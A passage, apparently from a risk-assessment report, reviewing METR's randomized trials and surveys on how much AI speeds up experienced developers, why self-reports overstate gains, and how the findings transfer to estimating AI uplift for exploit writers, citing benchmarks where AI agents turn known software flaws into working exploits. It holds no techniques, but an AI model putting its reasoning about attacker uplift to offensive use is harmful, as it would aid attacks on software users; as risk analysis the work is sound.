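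The choice of tasks and people may also have made AI look less useful than it was. The researchers reviewed the tasks and found them ordinary work for these projects, if a little short. But one participant later said they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and had left out big, open-ended work that was hard to describe in advance. AI might help most on those tasks. Heavy AI users might also have avoided a study that didn't let them use AI half the time. Becker and colleagues added this concern in a revised version of the paper. They noted that nobody had raised it during recruitment, but that one developer later gave it as a reason not to take part again. Both kinds of selection became a serious problem in METR's follow-up experiment.

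### Were the developers using AI badly?

Nearly all participants had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but 56 percent had never used Cursor. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that the trial had mainly measured the early part of a steep learning curve, when people are still working out how to fit a new tool into their habits.

The trial offers some evidence against this. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference, and developers did not clearly improve over the first 50 hours of use. The paper originally reported only one developer with more than 50 hours. That developer was faster with AI, and Willison quoted the result in support of his theory.

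According to a footnote in the revised paper, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours of Cursor use before the study. This developer was slower with AI, and combining the two developers' results changes the estimate for highly experienced users from about 25 percent faster to roughly no effect. Two people are too few to establish what long practice does, but the first developer's speedup is no longer much evidence for a learning curve.

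Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, also replied to Willison. He argued that inexperience with the tools does not explain why this trial came out differently, because some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience than these developers had. Before the results were known, most outside reviewers who raised concerns about experience were concerned about prompting skill, which the participants had. Rush added that heavy users might also get worse at programming without AI, in which case the trial would record a larger speedup for them even though the AI had not become more useful. He conceded that people may pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours, and that the study provides little evidence about those skills. Willison agreed that explaining the result by one factor was too simple, but he still found the developers' familiarity with their own code an especially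 persuasive explanation.

Skill with AI can also mean knowing when to stop using it. Quentin Anthony, one of the four developers who were faster with AI, took 38 percent less time on tasks that allowed it. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Anthony attributed the others' slowdown to people treating AI "more like a magic bullet" than like a tool, rather than to a lack of ability. That fits the over-optimism explanation, but it is one person's theory, and Anthony's own speedup may be partly luck because each developer did so few tasks.

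Some developers may have been willing to work more slowly because using AI was easier or more enjoyable. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, and the jsdom maintainer found that getting an agent to write repetitive tests was more fun than writing them, though probably not faster. After the trial, 69 percent of participants kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief that AI sped them up fully explains this, and think the developers also valued Cursor for other reasons.

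Hardly anyone in the trial tried some other ways of using AI. In normal use of Cursor, a model wrote at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per request. Running many attempts in parallel and having another model choose the best would cost more, but it might waste less of the developer's time. Becker and colleagues think this could improve reliability, though they note that earlier studies found speedups without it. The developers mostly used models that were among the best available in February and March 2025, when most of the work took place, so outdated models are not a good explanation for the slowdown.

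### What the authors do and do not claim

Becker and colleagues say their results are not evidence that AI fails to speed up most programmers, or evidence about work outside software development. They also leave open the possibility that the 16 developers gained on some tasks, and that people with far more practice would not be slowed down. Their explanation suggests large gains in some other settings, and they name small new projects and unfamiliar code as examples.

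Becker and colleagues thought that continued progress might soon turn the slowdown into a substantial speedup, even for these developers on these projects. In preliminary tests, they had agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from several of the same projects without human help. The agents often got the core of the task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer would have had to finish the job, and in early 2025 that could take longer than doing the whole task without AI.

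## How has the measured effect on developers changed since early 2025?

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed the result. By then, many programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The new estimates showed AI saving time, but the researchers warned against relying on them, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

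### The second experiment

METR (2026) used much the same design as the first trial and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers and 143 projects. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. The median developer had ten years of experience. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150.

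| Group | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Neither late-2025 estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a change since early 2025 is a little stronger. The gap between 19 percent more time and 18 percent less is just over twice its standard error, by a rough calculation that treats the two results as independent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen, and they brought different tasks.

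To explain the first trial's result, Becker and colleagues had suggested that AI would help more on small, new projects. The new recruits had more of those projects than the returning developers but gained less, which is slight evidence against that explanation. However, the difference between the two groups is well within what chance could produce, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to stay out of one group than the other.

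### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR had trouble recruiting and keeping developers because a growing share did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. One participant from the first trial was torn between wanting to help update the findings and liking AI too much to give it up. These developers probably include many of those who gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured speedup too small.

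Developers who did take part were also choosier about the tasks they submitted. In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 percent of them said they were leaving out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR gives no figure for the share of tasks left out. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured speedup too small.

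METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up. The bias would arise even if developers overestimated AI's effect on every task, as long as AI helped more, on average, with the tasks they held back.

METR thinks the refusals were mainly due to higher expectations of AI, but that the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour contributed. Some of the people who refused might have accepted at the old rate, so the rise in refusals is not a reliable measure of how much more useful AI had become.

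### How a sound trial can give the wrong answer

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. On 30 of them AI saves 80 percent of the time, and the developer withholds all 30 for fear of having to do them by hand. On the other 70 it saves 5 percent. The trial includes only those 70, so it compares an average of 57 minutes with an average of 60 and finds a saving of 5 percent. But if the developer can use AI for everything, the 100 tasks take 72.5 hours instead of 100, a saving of 27.5 percent:

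$$0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 27.5\%$$

The trial measures a speed multiple of 1.05, but the true multiple is 1.38. The randomization worked perfectly, and the 5 percent speedup is correct for the tasks that entered the trial. A trial ten times the size would give the same 5 percent, with a narrower confidence interval.

The size of the error depends on two numbers that the trial can't measure. This table shows the true saving when the measured saving is 5 percent, still assuming that all tasks take equally long without AI.

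| Share of tasks withheld | AI saves 25% on them | AI saves 50% on them | AI saves 80% on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 11% | 18.5% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 27.5% | 42.5% |

METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias and make the bottom row less likely. But developers may be especially reluctant to risk having to do long tasks by hand. If the 30 withheld tasks in the example would each take three hours without AI instead of one, the true saving would be 47 percent.

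The larger figures may also overstate AI's benefit because, as METR explains in its May note on task substitution, time savings can exceed the value gained. If a developer would never have spent twenty hours on a task by hand, counting eighteen hours saved exaggerates what AI contributed. A trial that leaves such tasks out may therefore miss a lot of saved time but much less value.

### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

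Even the submitted tasks did not always produce a fair comparison, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. METR does not say which way this shifts the result, but people presumably give up most often on tasks that are going slowly. The unaided tasks that remain would then be the quicker ones, which would again make AI look less useful than it is. If people abandoned tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, the trial would be less precise but not biased.

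Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for fifty minutes in between, recording the full hour hides most of the benefit, because the developer spent those fifty minutes on another job. Recording only the ten minutes makes AI look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out how much the interruptions slowed that other job. The estimate could therefore be biased in either direction, depending on how developers record their time.

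Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. Writing extra tests with AI takes time, so it reduces the measured speedup while improving the product. Poorer code would have the opposite effect. METR thought that these quality differences, unfinished tasks and overlapping work mattered less than the missing people and tasks.

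### How much does the effect vary?

A blogger independently analysed the data METR published. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample. The estimated speedup was 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the other tasks. The developer who appeared to benefit most had an estimated speedup of 25 percent.

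These figures are descriptive, and TFD gives no confidence intervals. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference between the groups. Any task that passes the cut-off must have been forecast to take more than an hour without AI, so the comparison partly separates long tasks from short ones. The highest of 57 noisy estimates is probably high partly because of luck, even though TFD's method pulls extreme results towards the average.

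TFD then guessed at the full result by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those present. This gave a speedup of about 20 percent. TFD does not claim that this corrects for selection, and it can't, because the data contain no twenty-hour tasks from the developer who avoided them. The reanalysis does suggest that developers had some idea of where AI would help, which METR's lower-bound argument requires.

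Another independent analysis, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), shows that the answer depends on the type of average. METR's regression estimates the proportional change in time on a typical task, while an employer might care more about the change in total hours. For the returning developers, AI cut the time by 18 percent on METR's measure and by 25 percent in total hours. In the first trial, it added 19 percent and 24 percent, respectively. The gap is larger in the example with 100 tasks, where METR's measure applied to the whole set would show AI cutting the time by 40 percent, against 27.5 percent in total hours. This is because METR's measure gives a lot of weight to the very large proportional savings on the 30 withheld tasks.

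Lijo also recalculated the first trial's confidence interval with a method designed for small numbers of participants. The new interval runs from 0.2 percent less time with AI to 42 percent more, so it just includes zero. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of tasks. The average slowdown was 19 percent, but AI could have helped on most tasks if it added a great deal of time to the rest.

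### Evidence since March 2026

METR's next randomized experiment avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. In the pilot, which METR reported on November 30, 2026, participants had eight hours of active work to shorten the running time of a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The result is evidence that newer models still make a considerable difference to skilled people, at least on a task with a clear score.

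That difference may not carry over to everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a natural experiment from the same month, measured what developers got done in their own jobs instead of on an assigned task, and found no gain from higher-scoring models. Both results can be right, because a better model directly improves the score on an optimization exercise, while at work a developer may still have to wait for a colleague to check the code.

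Research on companies supports that explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. But at the company that ordered its developers to double their pull requests, people reviewed less. He et al. regard the gains there as an upper bound, since the company set no limits on AI spending and strongly encouraged use of the tools.

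Specialists can still do worse with an agent than without one. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared robotics developers' work with and without an agent on two days at a company. Results with the agent were as good or better on both days for only one task, which involved highly repetitive code. The developers had little experience with agents, and the gap in code quality and readability narrowed by the second day, but the gap in how well the code worked mostly remained. The agent had done better in earlier, more benchmark-like tests by the same researchers.

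Other figures from 2026 suggest larger effects, but none comes from a study with a control group working without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how many hours of engineering effort each day's work represented for 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex. The share of working days that represented at least 24 hours of effort rose from 1 percent in late 2025 to 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this suggestive, not causal, evidence of uplift. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. A July entry in METR's *Notes* argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large effect but much smaller than the growth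 in code.

Reviews of the literature have not produced a single estimate either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used about five of them. They conclude that AI coding assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not justify simple conclusions that ignore context.

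METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. A METR (2026) progress report from the same month uses stronger language, saying the newer models cause "material acceleration." The raw estimates don't justify that wording by themselves, since both intervals include zero, but there is a reasonable case for it when they are combined with the likely direction of the biases and what participants told the researchers. Models have improved a good deal since then, but there still appears to be no trustworthy randomized estimate of how much current agents speed up experienced developers on their own projects, compared with no AI.

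### What the 19 percent figure can still support

The 19 percent slowdown is a historical result for particular tools, used by developers who knew their projects very well. It is still a counterexample to the argument that AI can't slow experts down because they are free to ignore it. Lijo's interval slightly weakens the counterexample, but it still makes the gains the developers had expected unlikely.

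The slowdown measured in early 2025 is no longer a sensible estimate of what AI does for experienced developers, so it can't be a sensible starting point for expert hackers in late 2026. The 18 percent saving would also be a poor central estimate, because it is probably a lower bound and comes from a handful of people using 2025 tools. The early-2025 figure might still be useful for estimating how much AI helped attackers at that time, if the causes of the slowdown also apply to attackers' work.

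### Why expert hackers would refuse too

A trial that asked professional exploit writers to do half their work without AI would probably face refusals too. This is an inference from the developer trials, but the reasons people gave for refusing had little to do with software development. They were used to AI and did not want to give it up for a modest hourly rate. Security specialists who are paid for the flaws they report may have another reason to refuse, because someone else could find the same flaw first while they work by hand.

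The hackers would also have to choose which targets to submit. Those who had seen an agent search a large program overnight would be reluctant to submit a target that they might have to spend weeks searching without AI. They might withhold other targets to keep them secret, which could bias the result in either direction. Unfinished work would be a bigger problem than it was for METR, because a search for a vulnerability might never find one. If hackers gave up sooner without AI, a comparison of completed exploits would leave out many of the cases where AI made the most difference.

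Recruiting more people would not fix this, because even a very large trial will tend to underestimate how much AI helps if the hackers who depend on it most stay away. For a risk assessment, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. Sample size is still an obstacle when the effect is small. Lijo calculates that detecting a 10 percent increase in time would take about 1,350 tasks, if they varied as much as those in METR's first trial. By the same calculation, a few dozen tasks could be enough to detect a halving of the time, although exploit work probably varies much more.

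## How reliable are experts' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up?

If expert hackers won't do half their work without AI for a trial, the obvious alternative is to ask them how much it helps. METR's first trial provides a rare check on such answers, because Becker and colleagues timed the developers and also asked them how much they thought AI sped them up.

### The perception gap

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI. The perception gap, meaning the difference between the speedup people believe they got and the measured one, was 39 percentage points. The developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but had actually worked 0.84 times as fast.

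Outside experts were further off. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the trial's result, giving them a detailed description of the trial and offering up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time taken by 39 percent, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent. At least one economist expected a large slowdown, but none of the machine-learning specialists expected any slowdown.

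The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But a correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, since someone who forecast exactly half the true time for every task would still have a correlation of 1.

They even had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. But they also expected AI to save time on some tasks where it slowed them down.

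The 39-point gap is a rough figure. The trial's confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the gap could be anywhere from 22 to 59 points, even if the developers' average belief is treated as exact. The questions also differed, since developers made a forecast for each task but afterwards gave a single estimate for the whole trial. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers may have forgotten how individual tasks went.

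### Why would people get this wrong?

People may overestimate how much time AI saves them because it makes work feel easier. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 836 people do short tasks, such as summarizing an article, either alone or with a chatbot. Another 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Their predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. AI did not save time overall, but people who used it rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale.

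Yu and colleagues suggest that the lower effort may explain the misjudged time. This is plausible, but the people who made the predictions had not done the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show anyone mistaking how hard a task felt for how long it took. One of METR's developers said they hadn't really thought about some of the problems when using AI, while another noticed no difference in effort.

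People may also overestimate how much time AI saves because they overlook their own work of instructing it and reading what it produces. Overlooked waiting time can't explain much of the error in the chatbot experiment, where the model took about three seconds to answer, and waiting took up only about 4 percent of the time on METR's AI-allowed tasks. Further experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people spent 49 seconds on prompts and 38 seconds on dealing with the answers, for tasks that took about a minute and a half without AI. People had expected AI to save 56 seconds, but it saved 7.5.

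System administrators, who keep organizations' computers running, may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In interviews for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), they described work that used to take days and now took minutes. They also put a lot of effort into making the AI's output usable, but mostly left that effort out when judging their productivity. Interviews can't show how much this extra work reduced the apparent saving.

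METR's developers logged their hours for every task, and their logs showed about the same slowdown as the screen recordings. If they overlooked the time AI added, they probably did so later, when they had to sum up weeks of work in one number.

People may also remember AI's successes better than its failures. A developer might easily forget losing ten minutes to a poor suggestion but remember saving three hours on an unfamiliar job. None of these studies tested this directly. Memories of the trial can't be the whole explanation, because the developers were about as optimistic before it as after it, and the economists were even more optimistic without having done any of the tasks.

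The web-server experiment suggests that people's estimates of how much a tool helps partly reflect what they already believed about it. Peng and colleagues asked the programmers who had used Copilot how much it had raised their productivity. They showed the control group a one-minute video about Copilot and asked how much it would have helped. The average answer in both groups was 35 percent.

Finally, developers who use AI on a task can't see how long it would have taken without AI. A developer who finishes a job in 90 minutes with AI and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand will report a saving of 25 percent. If it would actually have taken 75 minutes, AI made the job take 20 percent longer, and the developer has no way of finding out. The developer who forecast an hour for the exclamation-mark bug learned that it took 24 minutes by hand only because the coin flip ruled out AI.

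The missing comparison may be why practice doesn't correct the mistake. In the later experiments by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more convinced than others that AI was faster. They chose AI for 45 percent of the next tasks, while people who had worked alone chose it for 28 percent. However, people in these experiments predicted their unaided times well and their AI-assisted times badly, unlike the developer in the example, who did the reverse. Unaided times may be easier to guess for a two-minute task than for a two-hour one.

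### METR's survey of AI users

In May 2026 METR published a survey that used improved questions to try to get more reliable answers. Between February and April, 349 technical workers took part, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. They had been programming for 12 years on average but using AI agents for only seven months. METR recruited them through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about AI.

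METR asked one question about speed, which was how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was three times as long. It also asked three questions about the value of their work, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one value measure, respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

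METR expected the gain in speed to be higher than the gain in value, because people use AI for work they otherwise wouldn't have done. It gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by time saved, the whole week is 3.9 times as productive (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for cases where the gain measured on the new work greatly exceeds the gain in value.

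The answers were only moderately consistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to deliver a month's value should also say that they would have delivered half as much in one month without it, but answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information about the remaining two.

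METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They knew about the perception gap, which may have led them to adjust their answers towards the truth or to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards thinking they adjusted correctly.

Other surveys show that engineers can like a tool without thinking it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), which covers 2,898 engineers, 86 percent were satisfied with Copilot, but around 60 percent reported saving less than an hour.

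Across the research as a whole, perceived gains look better than measured ones. Wittig and Mailach found the most positive results in studies of what people perceived, and many more neutral and negative results in objective measurements. They add that a questionnaire that only lets people agree or disagree that AI helped may not distinguish people whom AI slowed down from people it didn't affect. In *Vibe Coding*, the highest claims, from users and vendors, exceed the lowest independent measurements by about 70 percentage points. But the review warns against treating the whole difference as bias, since the studies covered different tools and kinds of work. Timing also matters, because according to METR, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when people had better tools.

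### Experts estimating other people's gains

Estimates of how much AI helps skilled attackers often rest on similar testimony from practitioners, red teams (specialists who attack systems to test them) and panels. Practitioners at least have first-hand experience of the work, but panel members usually estimate how much AI would help somebody else. In that respect they are more like the economists and machine-learning specialists in METR's trial, whose forecasts were worse than the developers' own.

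Murray and colleagues assembled a careful expert panel for SaferAI, a research organization. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The specialists considered one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, and estimated how each part of the risk would change if the attackers had AI that could solve increasingly difficult security problems. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates individually.

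The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step in the attack would succeed. For quantities, disagreement also increased as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attacks has no such limit. A speed multiple has no upper limit either. If the same pattern holds, specialists who estimate how many times faster AI makes an exploit writer will probably give widely scattered answers, though this panel wasn't asked that question.

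Murray and colleagues also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation between the two was 0.8 for one specialist and only 0.08 for another, so some may be consistently overconfident or underconfident. One specialist's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the specialist had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer for one part of the risk at every level of AI capability.

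Discussion can catch slips like these, but it may not reveal an error that everyone shares. The economists in METR's trial were wrong by 58 points on average, and recruiting more of them would probably not have helped. The ransomware panel's estimates can't be compared with a measured result, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine specialists might be far from the truth.

### Subtracting 39 points

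METR's trial doesn't show which correction to apply to experts' self-reports. Its developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but the true ratio was 1.19. One could correct for this by subtracting 39 points from the reported time savings or by multiplying the reported time ratio by 1.49. Both corrections fit the trial's result, but they give very different answers for larger speedups. If an exploit writer reports saving 60 percent of their time, the first correction would put the true saving at 21 percent and the second at about 40 percent.

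| Reported speed multiple | After subtracting 39 points | After multiplying the time ratio by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 (METR's developers) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 (median in METR's survey) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

Subtracting 39 points also caps the speedup at about 2.6 times, even for someone who reported that AI had cut their time to nothing. A risk assessor who used this rule would therefore be assuming from the start that AI can't make an expert three times as fast. The rule would also make a person who noticed no effect appear to have been severely slowed down.

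Developers can also underestimate how much AI helps them, so a self-report is not a safe upper limit. In the web-server experiment, which also recorded both estimates and times, Copilot users estimated a 35 percent productivity gain, equivalent to taking 26 percent less time. They actually finished in 56 percent less time than the control group, so their estimate was about 30 points too low. Applying the correction by subtracting 39 points would turn their estimate into a slowdown, even though they worked more than twice as fast as the control group.

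The gap may also have changed since early 2025, but it is hard to say in which direction. In METR's second trial, the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI. If they still believed that AI saved them 20 percent, the gap had almost disappeared. If they believed they were three times as fast (67 percent less time), like the median respondent in the later survey, it had grown to 49 points. The developers' error would explain only part of that larger gap, because the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR reports that some developers claimed very high speedups, and warns that such claims can be quite unreliable.

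People's own estimates of their speedup are sometimes lower than other estimates. In its February note on coding transcripts, METR had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI, and compared this with the time seven of its staff had spent. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. When METR asked several of these people how much faster AI had made them that day, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. METR considers the transcript figures a soft upper bound, partly because its staff specialize in their tasks and, even without AI, would do them faster than a typical engineer. So their own answers may well be closer to the truth. If they had already lowered their answers because of the perception gap, subtracting 39 points would correct the same error twice.

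The first trial supports putting a wider range around any self-reported speedup, one that includes the possibility that a modest reported speedup is really a slowdown. It doesn't show how much to correct estimates from other people using other tools.

### What self-reports are good for

Surveys are cheap, and AI companies can easily run them on their own staff. They can also reveal things that a trial misses. For example, METR asked developers and learned that they were holding back tasks. METR still expects careful survey questions to be useful, especially alongside records of how people spend their time. It suggests that companies also ask managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the value of the work more objectively than the people doing it.

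Experts may estimate relative speedups more reliably than absolute ones. METR's developers ranked their tasks reasonably well by how much AI would help, so exploit writers might be able to say whether AI helps more with understanding a program or with building the exploit. Asking the same people every few months could also show how the speedup is changing, as long as their bias stays roughly constant.

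Asking expert hackers about particular events would probably work better than asking how many times faster AI makes them. They can say how many hours their last exploit took, which targets they had given up on, and whether they have since succeeded against any of those targets with AI. Their answers can still be wrong, but they don't have to imagine how the same job would have gone without AI. The answers would also show whether AI lets them do things they couldn't do before.

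## Which causes of the slowdown also apply to writing exploits?

A risk assessor can ask which causes of the slowdown among METR's developers also apply to exploit writers, instead of asking exploit writers how much AI helps them. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes: over-optimism about AI, familiarity with the code, large and complex projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge. They made no claim about hackers, so most of the comparisons in this section are inferences. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed to the 19 percent slowdown, so the comparisons can suggest whether to raise or lower an estimate, but not by how much.

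### The five causes

Exploit writers differ most in how well they know the code. Some specialists have studied one browser or one kernel (the core of an operating system) for years. They resemble METR's developers, whom AI slowed down most on work they could do from memory, so METR's result may apply fairly well to them. Other experts move from target to target or have only compiled code to work from. They have a lot to learn at the start of each job, and AI seemed to help METR's developers with that kind of learning, so the result probably understates how much AI helps these experts.

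Many experts are somewhere in between. Even one of METR's developers learned from Cursor about a testing function in their own project, and a browser specialist who wrote none of the browser's code presumably has more such gaps. It is less certain that AI helps with compiled code than with unfamiliar source code, because AI may also be worse at reading compiled code. The main security experiments in this section all gave the AI source code.

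Attackers' most valuable targets are at least as large as the developers' projects. V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, has millions of lines of code. But an exploit writer who already has a flaw mainly needs to understand the parts of the program it affects, while a maintainer's change has to fit the rest of the project. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 898 known flaws in real software and two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. With standard defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 percent of the flaws in ordinary applications, 21 percent in V8 and 6 percent in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues attribute the kernel's difficulty to factors such as unpredictable timing and the lack of information after a crash, not to its size. The comparison is rough because the three groups of flaws came from different sources,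 but it gives no sign that size alone makes AI much less useful once somebody has found a flaw. Someone searching a whole browser for a flaw is in a position more like that of METR's developers.

The unwritten knowledge in METR's trial was largely about a project's history and conventions, such as why a particular line had to stay. An exploit depends on what the program does, which an agent can find out by running it. Exploit writers also have unwritten knowledge, about which approaches work and which waste time, but AI may not always need it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 known flaws in V8. For one of these flaws, Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed a plan and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying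 that it did so without any public information on the technique.

In that case the specialists had expected too little, whereas METR found over-optimism. Lee and Brumley report other cases where experienced exploit researchers expected a flaw to yield much less than Mythos Preview got out of it. An expert with low expectations won't waste time on a useless tool, but may also ignore a useful one. Exploit writers who expect too much may overuse AI, as METR's developers seem to have done.

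The fifth cause, unreliable output, also applies to exploits. Even Mythos Preview failed on more than four fifths of the flaws in ExploitGym. But these failures often waste less of an exploit writer's time, because an automatic test can catch them, whereas METR's developers had to read a suggestion to find out that it was wrong.

### Tidiness, reliability and stealth

METR's developers also had to meet their projects' standards for documentation, tests and style. Agents working alone often failed to meet such standards even when they got the core of a task right. A one-off exploit may need only the core, so output that a maintainer would have to spend an hour finishing could already be good enough for an attacker. This is a reason to expect AI to do more for attackers than it did for the developers.

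Exploits sometimes have to meet other standards that are just as demanding. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, so reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. ExploitBench sets a modest reliability requirement by crediting an exploit only if it works in three runs with different memory layouts. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on a slightly different version of the program or whether security software would detect them. They warn against treating their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

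Standard defences also make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with these defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. An expert given an exploit that works only with the defences off still has much of the job to do, like a maintainer given a half-finished change. AI may help with that work too. For one V8 flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview produced one that worked almost every time.

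| Feature of the work | Exploit writer most like METR's developers | Exploit writer least like them | AI's benefit to the second, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimism | Judges AI by how the work feels | Drops AI when it fails, or never trusted it | Larger if they avoid wasted effort, smaller if they ignore useful help |
| Familiarity | Has studied one browser or kernel for years | Has a new target, or only compiled code | Larger, with more doubt about compiled code |
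| Size and complexity | Searches an entire browser or kernel | Has a known flaw in one part of it | Larger |
| Unreliable output | Has to read each attempt | Can test attempts automatically | Much larger |
| Unwritten knowledge | Needs facts about the target that nobody wrote down | Can learn what matters by running the program | Larger |
| Tidiness | Writes tools that a team will maintain | Writes a one-off exploit | Larger |
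| Reliability and stealth | Needs one success on a test machine | Has to succeed unnoticed at the first attempt | Smaller |

Most rows suggest larger gains for exploit writers, but counting rows is a poor way to reach a conclusion. An expert who knows the target well and gets only one attempt could gain less than the developers in METR's trial, while someone with a known flaw, an unfamiliar program and a good test could gain far more.

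### Running an exploit instead of reading it

The two jobs probably differ most in how people check the result. A maintainer who receives a code change has to decide whether it solves the right problem, breaks anything else, and will be practical to maintain for years. Automatic tests check only part of this. An expert can often check an exploit just by running it and seeing whether it has the intended effect.

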